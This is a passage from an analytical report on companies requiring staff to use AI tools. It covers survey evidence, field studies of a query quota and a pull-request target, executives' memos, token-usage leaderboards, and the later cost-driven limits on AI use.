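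Finance chiefs gave a more favorable account, but their own figures only partly supported it. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 senior finance executives at about the same time. Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta run the main survey, and the researchers declared no financial conflicts. The executives thought AI had raised output per worker by an average of 1.8% in 2025. The researchers also asked how much AI had changed revenue and employment. Those answers implied that revenue per worker had risen by only about 0.8% in finance and other high-skill services and 0.4% in sectors such as manufacturing.

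Baslandze and colleagues think the difference probably reflects a delay, since better products and faster work take time to bring in revenue. That is plausible, and the executives expected the revenue-based gains to roughly double in 2026. But the METR trial suggests that people may overestimate what AI does for them. Delay will look like the better explanation if revenue catches up with the executives' impressions over the next few years.

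### Leaders, staff and the work of checking

Leaders tend to expect more from AI than their staff do. In NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), Yotzov and colleagues also surveyed about 3,000 US employees, who expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 0.9% over three years, while US executives expected about 2.3%. Employees thought AI would increase employment at their firms by 0.5%, while executives predicted a 1.2% cut. Greater experience with AI doesn't explain the executives' optimism, since both groups used it for less than two hours a week.

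Employer reviews suggest that staff have become more negative about AI. *Why office workers are turning against AI* (Merchant, 2026) quotes an analysis by Glassdoor, a website where employees review their employers. The share of reviews mentioning AI that were positive about it fell from 81% in 2019 to 43% in 2026, when 53% were negative. People at director level and above were among the most positive, while almost all the insurance claims adjusters who mentioned AI were negative. Of the criticisms, 20% were about being replaced, 14% about employers forcing AI tools on staff, and 9% about the company moving too slowly on AI.

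Merchant, a technology industry critic who sells newsletter subscriptions, argues that people like AI at work when they can decide how to use it. Leaders can use it as they please and rarely get into trouble for its mistakes, while an accountant has to answer for every wrong figure. The Glassdoor data only partly fit this argument, because software engineers, most of whom are not leaders, were also more positive than negative. The kind of work probably matters too. Reviews are a poor measure of how many employees object to AI, since people choose whether to write one and whether to mention AI in it.

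Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, and his colleagues compared managers' and employees' views of AI with company accounts. Managers' comments on AI in about 10,000 earnings calls were consistently optimistic, but their optimism had no significant relationship with productivity. Employees' opinions of AI in millions of Glassdoor reviews were strongly related to it. Ma concludes that hostility among staff reduces the benefits of AI. The cause could also run the other way, because staff are likely to think better of AI where it works. In either case, a board would learn more about an AI rollout from the staff than from the chief executive's remarks to investors.

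Staff may be less enthusiastic partly because they have to check what AI produces. *The Fast and Spurious* (Afroz, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 415 software practitioners. Frequent AI users said they finished tasks faster and produced more, but also had more code to review. One wrote that AI does 70% of the work in minutes, but that reviewing can make the remaining 30% take almost as long as the whole job used to. Overall, respondents' ratings were close to "no change".

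This burden often falls on someone other than the person who used AI. Workers in the Founder Reports survey, for example, repaired colleagues' AI-based work. If engineers submit 40% more pull requests and each still needs the same human review, colleagues will spend 40% more time reviewing. A count of each engineer's output would include the extra requests but not the reviewers' time. AI can do some of the reviewing, but these surveys don't measure how much it does.

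### How large gains can shrink

An engineer can write code twice as fast while the company's sales per employee hardly change. Writing code is only 25% to 35% of the work of developing software, according to Dubach (2026), a commentator on technology. The rest includes planning, testing, meetings and releases. Faster coding can therefore raise output only so far, a limit that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If coding takes up 30% of an engineer's time and AI reduces that to nothing, the engineer can produce at most 43% more, because the other 70% of the work takes as long as before.

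Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 100 are engineers. Each engineer works 40 hours a week and spends 12 of them writing code. The gain shrinks as follows:

- AI makes coding twice as fast, which saves each engineer six hours a week.
- Checking colleagues' AI-written code takes two more hours than before, so the saving falls to four hours. The engineer can now do 40 hours' worth of the old work in 36, and so produces 11% more.
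- Engineers are a tenth of the staff. If everyone contributes equally, the company's total output rises by 1.1%.
- Half of the additional software consists of features that no customer will pay for, so sales per employee rise by less than 0.6%.

The engineer in this example can truthfully report coding twice as fast while an executive, whose sales vary by several percent a year for other reasons, truthfully reports no visible effect. A delay would make the effect even harder to see. The J-curve predicts such a delay, and when one company mandated a doubling of output, the gains came only late.

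By the same arithmetic, company-wide gains could grow if AI also sped up testing, planning and reviewing, because coding's share of the work would no longer limit them. They could also grow if the other 900 employees found good uses for AI. The US employees in the survey used AI for only about 1.8 hours a week, so even if it doubled what they did in that time, they would gain less than 5% of a 40-hour week. AI agents that work for hours while their users do something else could raise that figure considerably.

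A company's overall sales are therefore a poor test of an AI mandate, at least in its first year. A gain of half a percent would be worth having at a large company, but nobody could detect it in the accounts. Managers would learn more by comparing similar teams with and without the requirement on how long they take to release a finished change, including the time colleagues spend checking it.

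## Field studies of AI mandates inside firms

Two companies have given researchers detailed records from before and after an AI mandate. At a Chinese medical-device company, a monthly quota got many employees to try an AI assistant, but nearly a third of their queries repeated an earlier one or had nothing to do with work. At a software company, engineers met a target of doubling their output, but it took ten months, and people ended up reviewing a much smaller share of the code. Each mandate took effect at the same time for all the staff it covered, so the researchers had no comparable group to show what would have happened without it.

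### A quota of 200 queries a month

The medical-device company had some reason to think its assistant was useful. The company had adapted models from the Chinese AI firm DeepSeek to its own technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. According to Gong and colleagues, a salesperson could use the assistant to prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes, compared with 40 to 60 minutes by hand. *The Double-Edged Sword of Mandatory AI Adoption* (Gong, Li and Pu, 2026), a teaching case on the same company, adds that drafting business emails with it raised the response rate from 30% to 55%. These are examples of tasks that suit the tool, not trial results.

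The company opened the assistant to about 5,000 employees outside production on March 1, 2025. By the end of the month, only 14.8% had tried it. The chief executive's office then ordered all of the employees to send at least 200 queries a month. Anyone who sent fewer than 180 would get a warning the first time and, if it happened again, a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

By the end of April, 46% of these employees had used the assistant at least once, and by the end of June 59.1% had. Some would probably have tried it anyway as word spread, but that does not easily explain a threefold increase within a month of the order. Despite the threat of a fine, 41% had still not used it after three months, so either the company enforced the rule loosely or many employees were willing to risk the fine.

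The assistant showed employees a running count of their queries for the month, which made it easy to stop at the target. Among those who used it in a given month, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220. Many also waited until late in the month. A workday in the first half of the month accounted for about 3% of the month's queries, compared with 7% to 8% for each of the last few workdays.

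Gong and colleagues had the text of the queries as well as the counts. They classed a query as low quality if it exactly repeated one that the same employee had sent earlier that month, or if a language model classified it as personal or off-task. Under the 200-query target, 31% of queries were low quality. The model's classifications closely matched those of three people who labeled a sample of 1,000 queries. The 31% could be too high because people sometimes repeat a question to get a better answer, or too low because it excludes old queries resent with one word changed and pointless queries that are about work.

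Requiring people to use AI can make sense if they would otherwise never find out what it does. Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI* argues that compulsory use can help employees understand a tool's benefits and learn to use it productively. CUHK Business School describes research suggesting that a short period of structured use lets skeptical staff evaluate a system for themselves. The medical-device company's figures support a short requirement better than a permanent one. About 31% of the employees used the assistant for the first time in April, 9% in May and 4% in June. Most of these first uses came within a month, but employees still had to fill the quota every month after that.

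### Halving the quota

After three months, branches told headquarters that employees found the target of 200 queries a month difficult and time-consuming. Headquarters responded in July by lowering the target to 100. It did not first review usage or the content of the queries to check whether employees were padding their counts, although the system had logged the full text of every query.

Headquarters announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, and branches interpreted it differently. Of the 42 branches that Gong and colleagues analyzed, 19 switched to the new target in July and eight did so later in the year. The other 15 were still enforcing the old target in December. Some branches had treated the memo as a guideline and waited for written instructions. A strict requirement can therefore stay in force after a decision to relax it, even without anyone defending it.

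This confusion let Gong and colleagues make a difference-in-differences estimate, using the branches still at 200 as the comparison group. Switching reduced queries by about 29 per employee per month, or 30% of the average. Low-quality queries accounted for 26 of the 29. New, work-related queries fell by about three. That fall could be chance, but the margin of error runs from a loss of 14 to a gain of 7, so the company may have lost some useful queries as well.

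The small average change in work-related queries hides two opposite changes. The table shows the estimated change in monthly queries per employee.

| Employees | All queries | Repeated or off-task | New and work-related |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −29 | −26 | −3 |
| Those who had sent 180 to 220 queries in at least one month under the old target | −59 | −39 | −20 |
| All others | +1 | −13 | +14 |

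People who had worked to meet the old quota sent about 20 fewer work-related queries a month after it fell. Those queries may have been useful, or just padding that mentioned work. Employees who had tried the assistant before its use was required also cut their repeated and off-task queries by about 38 a month, so the quota had evidently led even people interested in the tool to inflate their counts.

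Every branch had a target, so all these estimates compare a target of 100 with one of 200 and cannot show whether 100 was better than none. Some padding continued under the lower target. About 18% of queries were still low quality, and 11% of active users stopped at exactly 100. But a quarter of active users now went more than 10% beyond the target, compared with 5% before, so more people seemed to be using the assistant for reasons of their own.

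### Fewer queries and higher sales

Monthly sales per salesperson rose by about 7% after branches lowered their targets. Sales in those branches had not been growing faster than elsewhere before the change, and the result did not depend on any single branch. But Gong and colleagues had sales figures for only about 500 people in eight branches, and the margin of error puts the increase anywhere from about 1% to 15%.

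A 7% increase in sales is surprisingly large given that salespeople sent only about 30 fewer queries a month. If the time saved explained the whole increase, and sales rose in proportion to working time, each query would have had to take more than 20 minutes. Gong and colleagues also estimate that sales were about 0.025% lower in months when a salesperson sent one more repeated or off-task query. At that rate, 28 fewer such queries would correspond to an increase of only 0.7%.

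Staff rushed to fill the quota at the end of the month, which may have taken time away from closing sales and may explain some of the gap. Branches that acted promptly on the memo may also have had more attentive managers, who improved other things too. The true effect of the lower target could well be near the bottom of the range. Still, there is no sign that sending 30 fewer queries a month hurt sales, and it should have if those queries had been valuable.

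### A target of twice as many pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. In June 2025 the chief technology officer emailed the company's several hundred engineers a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company set this outcome target instead of a target for AI use, and it did not limit how much engineers could spend on AI tools.

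Output did double by April 2026, the tenth month after the email. The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests that month, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025, a 2.09-fold rise. The rise was 2.31-fold when counting only merged pull requests and including engineers who had none that month.

Because the mandate applied to everyone at the same time, He and colleagues could not isolate its effect. Claude Code, the coding tool that most of the developers came to use, arrived at the company at about the same time as the mandate, and Anthropic released three stronger models over the following months. A rise in output after June 2025 could have come from the mandate, the tool or the newer models.

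The researchers instead used difference-in-differences to estimate the effect of starting to use AI, which different developers did in different months. They compared developers who started with colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Of the 564 developers with enough data, 451 used AI at some point and 113 never did, according to the tools' logs.

This method removes anything that affected everyone equally in a given month, including any direct effect of the email. It also leaves out what may have been the mandate's main effect, getting developers to start using AI. He and colleagues found that output barely changed at the date of the mandate, which is evidence against an immediate surge but does not show that the mandate achieved little.

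In He and colleagues' preferred estimate, developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then grew with the amount of AI-written code they had accumulated. At the level of use in April 2026, the combined gain was 1.46-fold. The rest of the 2.09-fold rise occurred among both AI users and non-users, mostly in early 2026, and might have come from better models, automated reviewers or something unrelated to AI. He and colleagues therefore put AI's effect on the company's output between 1.5-fold and 2.09-fold.

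The lower end of that range is less secure than it looks. Productive developers accumulate AI-written code faster, so some of the apparent gain from experience may only reflect who the productive developers were in a given month. Other methods, which estimate one average gain over all the months when a developer used AI, give smaller figures:

| How the estimate allows for changes across the company | Average rise in pull requests |
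|---|---|
| A single adjustment for the period after the mandate | 42% |
| A separate adjustment for every month | 22% |
| Comparison only with developers who had not yet started using AI, using one standard method | 14%, borderline evidence |
| The same comparison, using another standard method | 18%, could be chance |

These averages include months of light use, so they should be lower than the gain in April 2026. The two strictest methods may also underestimate the effect. By 2026 few developers had yet to start using AI, and their output was rising too. About a third of these supposed non-users had submitted at least one pull request that the company labeled as AI-written. The evidence that AI raised output at this company is fairly strong, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

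### Who gained, and what it cost

The heaviest quarter of AI users roughly tripled their output, average users gained 5% to 26%, and light users gained nothing. A developer with a lot of suitable work will both use AI more and finish more, so these figures don't show that making light users send more requests would triple their output. When managers at the medical-device company demanded more use, much of the additional use was padding.

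Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories (collections of code) created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain could be due to chance. This fits METR's 2025 trial, in which AI slowed experienced developers working on large, mature projects. The newer repositories also used more modern programming languages and tools, so age may not fully explain the difference. Gains were similar for junior and senior engineers. Managers had the largest proportional gain, at 86%, perhaps because AI let people who had written little code contribute again.

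Spending on AI rose much faster than output. The company spent $42 per developer on Claude Code tokens in July 2025 and $856 in April 2026, about 20 times as much, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. The token cost of a pull request went from less than $2 to about $19. These figures probably exaggerate the increase, because the July figure leaves out spending on Cursor, which the company dropped in February 2026. Each additional pull request cost about $45 in tokens. That is little compared with an engineer's pay, but it doesn't include the time colleagues spent reviewing the code.

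Output also rose more slowly than token use at JetBrains, which makes programming tools. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) followed 404 JetBrains engineers for five weeks. Engineers made only about 10% more commits in weeks when they used twice as many tokens, so a company that pays for 20 times as many tokens should not expect close to 20 times as much code. The extra tokens were not necessarily wasted, because technical staff also used AI agents for analysis, research and planning, which commit counts miss.

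### Whether the extra pull requests were real work

A study by He and colleagues found little sign that engineers were splitting changes to double their pull request counts. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. The number of pull requests for features and bug fixes grew faster than the total, so engineers did not reach the target by adding routine maintenance.

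Longer hours explain only a little of the increase. Developers were active on about one more day a month, which accounts for at most a fifth of the increase, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%.

The evidence on size is less clear when He and colleagues compare AI users with coworkers in the same month. Pull requests rose by about 15% here, while total changed lines rose by only 6%, an increase that could be due to chance. But the average pull request did not shrink, so it remains unlikely that AI users were only splitting the same work into more pull requests. A larger pull request may also contain wordier code without accomplishing more, since AI tools often write more lines than a person would.

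The growth in bug fixes could mean that developers were repairing faults that AI had introduced. To test this, He and colleagues looked at what developers did after merging an AI-written change. The developers were more likely than usual to open a fix in the same repository within a week, but they were also more likely to open a new feature, by about the same amount. They therefore seem to have been busier in general, not just with repairs. The test covers only fixes by the same developer, so it would miss faults that a colleague repaired.

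A count of pull requests is harder to inflate than a count of queries, which may be why He and colleagues found less gaming than Gong and colleagues did. An employee can send a pointless query in seconds without anyone noticing, but a pointless pull request has to get past a reviewer. This protection depends on reviewers reading the code.

### Who reviewed the extra code

Pull requests at the software company grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The company coped mainly by having AI tools review much of the code.

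| Share of pull requests with | Before the mandate | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. Reviewers were not working less, since the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds. The typical reviewer still commented on only about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

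The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, which is some evidence that quality did not collapse. Automated reviewers may catch many of the faults that people used to. But reversals are a crude measure of quality, because a team can leave poor code in place for years. They also miss some of the faults that matter most for safety.

Careful human review remained slow. Before the surge in volume, the slowest tenth of pull requests with written comments took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Pull requests overall moved faster by then, but only because more of them skipped this kind of review. The company's target counted merged pull requests, so it measured neither the slower reviews nor the skipped ones.

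Reviewers elsewhere report similar strain. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company where AI tools were widely available. Among those who could compare, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder since colleagues began writing code with AI, while 22% said easier. The response rate was only about 9%, and overloaded reviewers may have been more likely to respond.

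Using AI to help with code reviews did not seem to solve reviewers' difficulty keeping up. Most respondents thought it made their reviews better and faster, but those who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who did not. Newman and colleagues think this may be because overloaded reviewers turn to AI. The software company that He and colleagues studied went further and replaced some human review with automated review, which reduced reviewers' work but left that code without a human reviewer.

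Heilman and colleagues found that Microsoft engineers reviewed more of their coworkers' pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot heavily, so more AI use does not always reduce reviewing. Reviewing falls behind when the volume of new code grows faster than the time people have to read it, and a target for merged pull requests rewards engineers for writing code but not for reviewing it.

### The productivity pressure paradox

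A mandate can also fail because it leaves people no time to learn the tool. Miller, Choudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Maybe We Need Some More Examples*, call this the productivity pressure paradox. Managers expect more output because staff have AI, so they tighten deadlines. Developers then lack the time to learn to use AI well and return to familiar methods, so output doesn't rise as expected.

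Suppose a developer spends four hours a week for eight weeks, or 32 hours, learning to use an assistant well, and then saves four hours a week. The developer breaks even after 16 weeks and is still 12 hours behind at the end of week 13, about three months in. Raising the developer's workload in week one makes it harder to spend those 32 hours, and a manager who judges the tool in week 13 will think it wastes time.

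Miller and colleagues interviewed 27 pairs of developers at a large software company that strongly promoted AI. The members of each pair had the same team, manager and main programming language, and similar seniority, but one used GitHub Copilot much more than the other. Over eight weeks in April and May 2025, the median frequent user used it on 33 days and the median infrequent user on 5.5. The researchers interviewed the infrequent user first, then asked the frequent user how they had dealt with the obstacles their teammate had described.

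Frequent users more often treated Copilot as a collaborator. When it failed, they divided the task into smaller parts or reworded the request, while infrequent users more often gave up. One developer tried to use Copilot to change 15 files, ran into errors and went back to editing by hand. Both groups described pressure to produce more and too little time to learn. One developer had been told that better prompts would save time, but called finding the time to practice a "chicken or egg problem". Demonstrations on the team's own code helped more than general courses on AI.

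Pressure alone cannot explain who learns to use AI. Both members of each pair had the same manager and much the same working conditions, yet only one became a frequent user. Some frequent users set aside time despite their deadlines, and others said the fear of falling behind motivated them, so pressure may discourage some people and motivate others.

Interviews are better evidence of how people experience pressure than of how it affects their output. Miller and colleagues did not measure output or compare teams that had time to learn with teams that lacked it. A developer who dislikes AI may also cite lack of time because it is an acceptable reason at a company that promotes AI. The researchers counted only Copilot use, so some infrequent users may have relied on other AI tools. Several of the researchers worked at Microsoft, which sells Copilot, though their conclusion does not reflect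 well on companies that only buy licenses.

The software company that doubled its output partly supports Miller and colleagues' account. It set a demanding target, but it also gave engineers a year to reach it, encouraged them to experiment and paid for as much AI as they wanted. A stronger test would compare it with a company that set the same target but gave engineers no time or money to learn. If engineers at both made similar gains, the paradox would be much less convincing.

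The padding at the medical-device company may be a version of the same problem. Its employees had to make 200 queries a month on top of their usual work or face a fine. Repeating an old query took much less thought than working out which tasks suited the assistant, so padding was the quickest way for busy employees to comply.

### Judging a mandate after three months

By the end of June 2025, the medical-device company's mandate had introduced many employees to an assistant that some found useful, but the size of the quota was also producing thousands of pointless queries. The share of employees who had tried the assistant had quadrupled, so the usage figures alone would have made the mandate look more successful than it was. An executive who heard only the complaints from branches might have wrongly concluded that the assistant itself was useless.

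The software company's mandate would have looked disappointing at the same stage. Figures from He and colleagues imply about 26 pull requests per developer in July 2025, up from 21 before the mandate but well short of the target of 42. The drawbacks were easier to see than the benefits, because automated reviews overtook human ones within months. An executive who canceled the program that autumn would have missed most of the gain in output.

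Time alone probably did not produce that gain. Developers' output tracked how much they had used AI more closely than how long they had been using it, and the average gain hardly grew between the third and sixth months after they started. Output also showed no clear initial fall of the kind the J-curve predicts. A company whose engineers have barely used a tool after three months has little reason to expect that waiting another seven months will double their output.

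The medical-device company already had evidence of the padding, which a manager could have found in an afternoon by reading a few hundred queries. The software company needed more time to judge its mandate. It could not have measured most of the gain in the third month because that gain had not yet happened.

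## Company memos, usage targets and reversals

Few companies let researchers examine their records, so most of what outsiders know about AI mandates comes from memos, company statements and press reports. Executives at the companies below gave various reasons for requiring staff to use AI, but none appears to have cited a measured effect on those employees' work. In 2026 several of these companies stopped ranking employees by AI use or began to limit that use, often because it had become expensive, but most of them still expect staff to use AI.

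### What companies required

Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, published his memo on AI use himself in April 2025, saying it was already leaking. He called effective AI use "a fundamental expectation of everyone at Shopify" (Fortune, 2025) and told teams that wanted more staff to first show why AI could not do the work. Three weeks later Luis von Ahn, chief executive of the language-learning company Duolingo, announced a similar policy. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Duolingo would hire people only for work it could not automate, stop using contractors for work AI could handle, and make AI part of performance reviews.

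Business Insider reported in June 2025 that Julia Liuson, then head of Microsoft's developer division, had told managers that using AI was "no longer optional" and should count when they judged performance. That August, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said on a podcast that he had given engineers until the end of the week to start using the company's coding assistants and had dismissed some who missed the deadline without a good reason.

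Some Chinese companies set numerical targets for AI use. Huxiu's *多少大厂牛马正在被强迫使用AI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that an internet company in Shenzhen requires AI to write more than 80% of each programmer's code. It also quotes Luo Fuli, who leads work on large AI models at the electronics company Xiaomi, as saying that team members who had fewer than 100 conversations a day with AI could resign.

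| Company | Requirement | Consequence for staff | Reason given or reported | Effect cited publicly | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopify | Everyone learns to use AI; teams must justify new hires | Part of performance and peer reviews | Better software for merchants | Lütke's impression of huge individual gains | Dropped a usage leaderboard |
| Duolingo | Staff use AI wherever it can help | Part of performance reviews | Learning early | None reported | Removed AI use from reviews |
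| Coinbase | Engineers start using coding assistants within days | Dismissal of some who did not | Slow voluntary adoption | None reported | Set a goal for AI to write over half its code |
| Microsoft's developer division | Everyone uses AI | Part of performance reviews | Low use of Microsoft's own tools | None reported | Microsoft cut back access to a rival's coding tool |
| Meta | Staff show "AI-driven impact" | Affects bonuses and promotion | Faster change; uneven use | More ad clicks, from AI in its products | Staff leaderboard closed; limits on use |
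| Google | Some software engineers use AI | Managers may count it in reviews | Efficiency | None reported | Had no mandate in mid-2025 |
| Accenture | Staff learn and use AI | No promotion; departure for those who don't retrain | Need for AI skills | None reported | Chief executive restated the promotion rule |
| Shenzhen internet company | AI writes over 80% of code | May lower the quarterly rating | None reported | None reported | None reported |
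| Xiaomi's AI model team | 100 AI conversations a day | Invitation to resign | None reported | None reported | None reported |

The effects cited for Shopify and Meta are weak evidence for requiring staff to use AI. Lütke wrote in his memo that he had seen colleagues use AI to get "100X the work done". That is an impression, and the developers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged even whether AI made them faster or slower. eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* (2026) gives Meta's figure, a 3.5% rise in ad clicks on Facebook. It measures the effect of AI in Meta's advertising system, which could improve even if no employee used an AI assistant.

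Most of these companies made AI use part of a review rather than setting a fixed penalty. A Google spokesperson told The Wall Street Journal that managers can decide whether to take it into account (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Goldman Sachs’ tech boss says tracking individual AI usage isn’t useful*). Managers can therefore excuse an engineer whose work doesn't suit AI, but staff are left unsure how much low usage would count against them.

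Meta has consistently said that its standard is impact, not usage, including through a spokesperson to IT Brew. Janelle Gale, its head of personnel, used the phrase "AI-driven impact" in 2025, and Meta's technology chief told staff that token usage alone is not a measure of impact, according to Quartz's *The tokenmaxxing hangover*. But Fortune cites a report that Meta also had an official dashboard of software engineers' token use. A company can track tokens to control costs without rating anyone on them. Testing Meta's statement would require comparing the ratings of engineers with equal results but different token counts, and only Meta has those records. Engineers who know about the dashboard but not how managers use it have a reason to keep their token counts up, whether or not the counts affect their ratings.

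### The reasons executives gave

Several executives argued that staff or companies that waited would fall behind. Micha Kaufman told staff at Fiverr that they would be "doomed" if they didn't master AI now. Management fashion, informational cascades, reputational herding or a sound forecast can produce this fear, so the fear alone does not show its cause. Huxiu's account of some Chinese offices fits management fashion best. It describes managers afraid of missing out on AI, a company whose staff made up AI achievements for a daily efficiency report, and employees who passed off their own proposals as AI-written to get them approved.

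Von Ahn's argument is closer to the reasonable case for acting early. He wrote that the sooner Duolingo learned to use AI responsibly, the better off it would be, and his original memo accepted "occasional small hits on quality" in order to move quickly. That case depends on being willing to stop. Duolingo later withdrew part of its policy, though it has not published any measurement that led it to do so.

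Low voluntary use was a common reason for adding pressure. eWeek reported that many engineers in Meta's internal surveys were not consistently using the available tools, and Business Insider reported a similar concern at Microsoft. This fits the argument that a requirement is a way to learn, but low use can also mean that a tool is poorly suited to the work. *‘I’m not going to force you’* (Munis, 2026) cites a survey by WalkMe, which sells software to help staff adopt new technology, in which more than a third of employees had skipped AI on some tasks because it would interrupt their work or take extra time.

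Armstrong set his deadline after Coinbase had bought its licenses, as the sunk-cost effect would predict. His demand can also be defended without that effect, since trying a tool for a few days takes little effort. Nobody at these companies is on record defending a mandate as a way to justify past spending or please investors, and few executives would be likely to give either reason publicly. Von Ahn posted his memo on LinkedIn, where investors and customers could see it, which fits Meyer and Rowan's theory that organizations adopt practices partly to look modern. Lütke's memo fits the theory less well, since he published it in response to a leak.

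Companies that sell AI can also use a mandate as advertising. The Wall Street Journal attributes this motive to Microsoft and Google, according to Huxiu. Accenture and the chip maker Nvidia have a similar interest. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March 2026 that an engineer earning $500,000 should use $250,000 worth of tokens.

### Tokenmaxxing

In early 2026, employees at several technology companies began competing to use the most tokens. A Meta employee built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's Claude models, which ranked the company's top 250 users. According to Huxiu, the total passed 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and the leading user accounted for 281 billion. At about three-quarters of a word per token, the leading user averaged roughly 80,000 words, or a short novel, every second for a month. AI agents reread a lot of text as they work, so a large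 total does not prove waste, but nobody could have checked more than a tiny part of that text.

Some employees deliberately inflated their AI usage figures. One engineer told *The Pulse*, The Pragmatic Engineer's newsletter about the software industry, that they asked AI questions an internal reference site could answer ten times faster, and had it build prototypes only to throw them away. The engineer was fairly new and worried about not seeming "AI-native" enough. Salesforce showed its engineers "minimum" and "ideal" levels of spending on AI. At Meta, some staff told AI agents to make meaningless code changes, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta's Claudeonomics AI token leaderboard was taken down* (2026).

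A quota for AI-written code leads to a different kind of gaming. At the Shenzhen company, software labels each piece of code as written by AI or by hand, and programmers post screenshots in a group chat to demand that the software's developers relabel code as AI-written. Some of these complaints are fair, because the system makes mistakes and recognizes only certain ways of working. But settling them doesn't help the company judge whether the code is good.

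These accounts show how people inflate usage, but they don't measure how common it is. The best estimate still comes from the Chinese medical-device company, where 31% of queries were repeated or off-task, but that company fined people instead of ranking them. Quartz cites a study of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub in which AI agents raised the volume of code by 741% but software releases by only 20%. If both figures refer to the same developers, the average release contained about seven times as much code as before. Some of that code may have made the releases better, but anyone who judged the agents by volume would have greatly overestimated their effect.

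### The retreat from counting usage

By summer 2026, many companies that had urged staff to use more AI were asking them to use less. Uber spent its projected AI budget for the year in four months and capped some coding tools at $1,500 a month per developer. Walmart also set limits. *Tech workers maxed out their AI use* (Tan, 2026) reports that Meta told employees in June that it would limit use after an "exponential increase" in costs. *The tokenmaxxing hype didn’t last long* (LeadDev, 2026) lists Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Uber among the companies that had ended or scaled back their token leaderboards. In July, *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported that incentives were changing in response to the cost.

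Bills rose partly because of how AI companies charge. Under a flat fee, extra queries cost the employer nothing, so a usage target doesn't raise the bill even if half the queries are useless. 404 Media's *Companies Are Throttling Employees’ AI Use Because It’s Too Expensive* describes a shift to charging business customers by the amount they use. Under that pricing, requiring staff to use more tokens raises the bill. At one company, monthly spending had tripled to more than $15 million. Staff were also giving agents tasks that ran for hours, and many used the most powerful models for everything. AT&T's AI chief, Andy Markus, told Tan that companies can save up to 90% by choosing less advanced models.

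Cost prompted the limits at Meta and Uber, but a lack of evidence of benefits made the spending harder to defend. Andrew Macdonald, Uber's chief operating officer, said the company could not yet directly link its AI use to the number of useful features it shipped. Uber also lacked this evidence when AI use was cheap, so the lack seems to have become a concern because costs rose.

A company that caps spending still needs that evidence. Suppose an engineer costs $15,000 a month and produces work worth the same amount. Spending $1,500 a month on tokens pays off if it makes the work more than 10% more valuable, while spending $5,000 requires a gain of more than 33%. A company that doesn't know the gain can't tell whether a $1,500 cap stops waste or prevents profitable work. Not every company set a cap. An engineering leader at the data company Databricks said its AI budget for engineers was still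 unlimited, according to The Next Web's *The tokenmaxxing era is over. Now companies are ‘tokenminimizing’*.

The reason Claudeonomics closed in April is less clear. The notice on the dashboard said it closed because employees had shared its data outside Meta, and a spokesperson said the employee who built it chose to take it down. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Meta and Amazon ended their tracking after employees used AI for useless tasks. The leaderboard disappeared within days of a press report about it and two months before Meta announced its limits. That timing suggests embarrassment was a likelier reason than cost, though senior managers may also have learned about the gaming from the press report.

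Shopify and Duolingo both gave reasons based on experience. In an interview reported in Podcast Digest's *Tobi Lütke* (2026), Lütke said that Shopify's leaderboard "led to immediate really bad effects", so the company removed it. Shopify kept the mandate but changed how it applies pressure. It still shows employees how their token use compares with others' in their department, and in reviews it tells engineers how much more a colleague who has fully adopted AI achieves.

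Duolingo went further and stopped evaluating AI use in reviews. Von Ahn said employees had asked whether the company wanted them to use AI for its own sake, and that the policy pushed AI into work where it "did not fit". The timing fits his account better than a quick retreat from bad publicity, though embarrassment may have contributed. The backlash against the policy began almost at once, with some customers saying they were deleting the app. In May 2025 von Ahn responded by assuring staff that AI would not replace them, but he did not withdraw the review policy until later. His account describes staff opinion rather than measured output, but that opinion is still evidence, and the company acted on it.

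These reversals count against the strongest version of escalation theory, in which executives who have publicly committed themselves refuse to back down. Von Ahn and Lütke had both signed widely read memos. But most of the companies dropped only the metric, and dropping a leaderboard is much easier than admitting that a mandate was a mistake.

The move to cut AI use also has some features of a management fashion. It has a name, "tokenminning", and a manifesto by Rob May, whose company, Neurometric, helps businesses use AI more efficiently. A company that cuts its AI use because others are doing so has no better evidence than it had when it copied their leaderboards. Executives told Peck in November 2026 that most companies still had not worked out what to do after giving staff access to AI (*AI's anti-change agents*, 2026).

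### Judging results instead of usage

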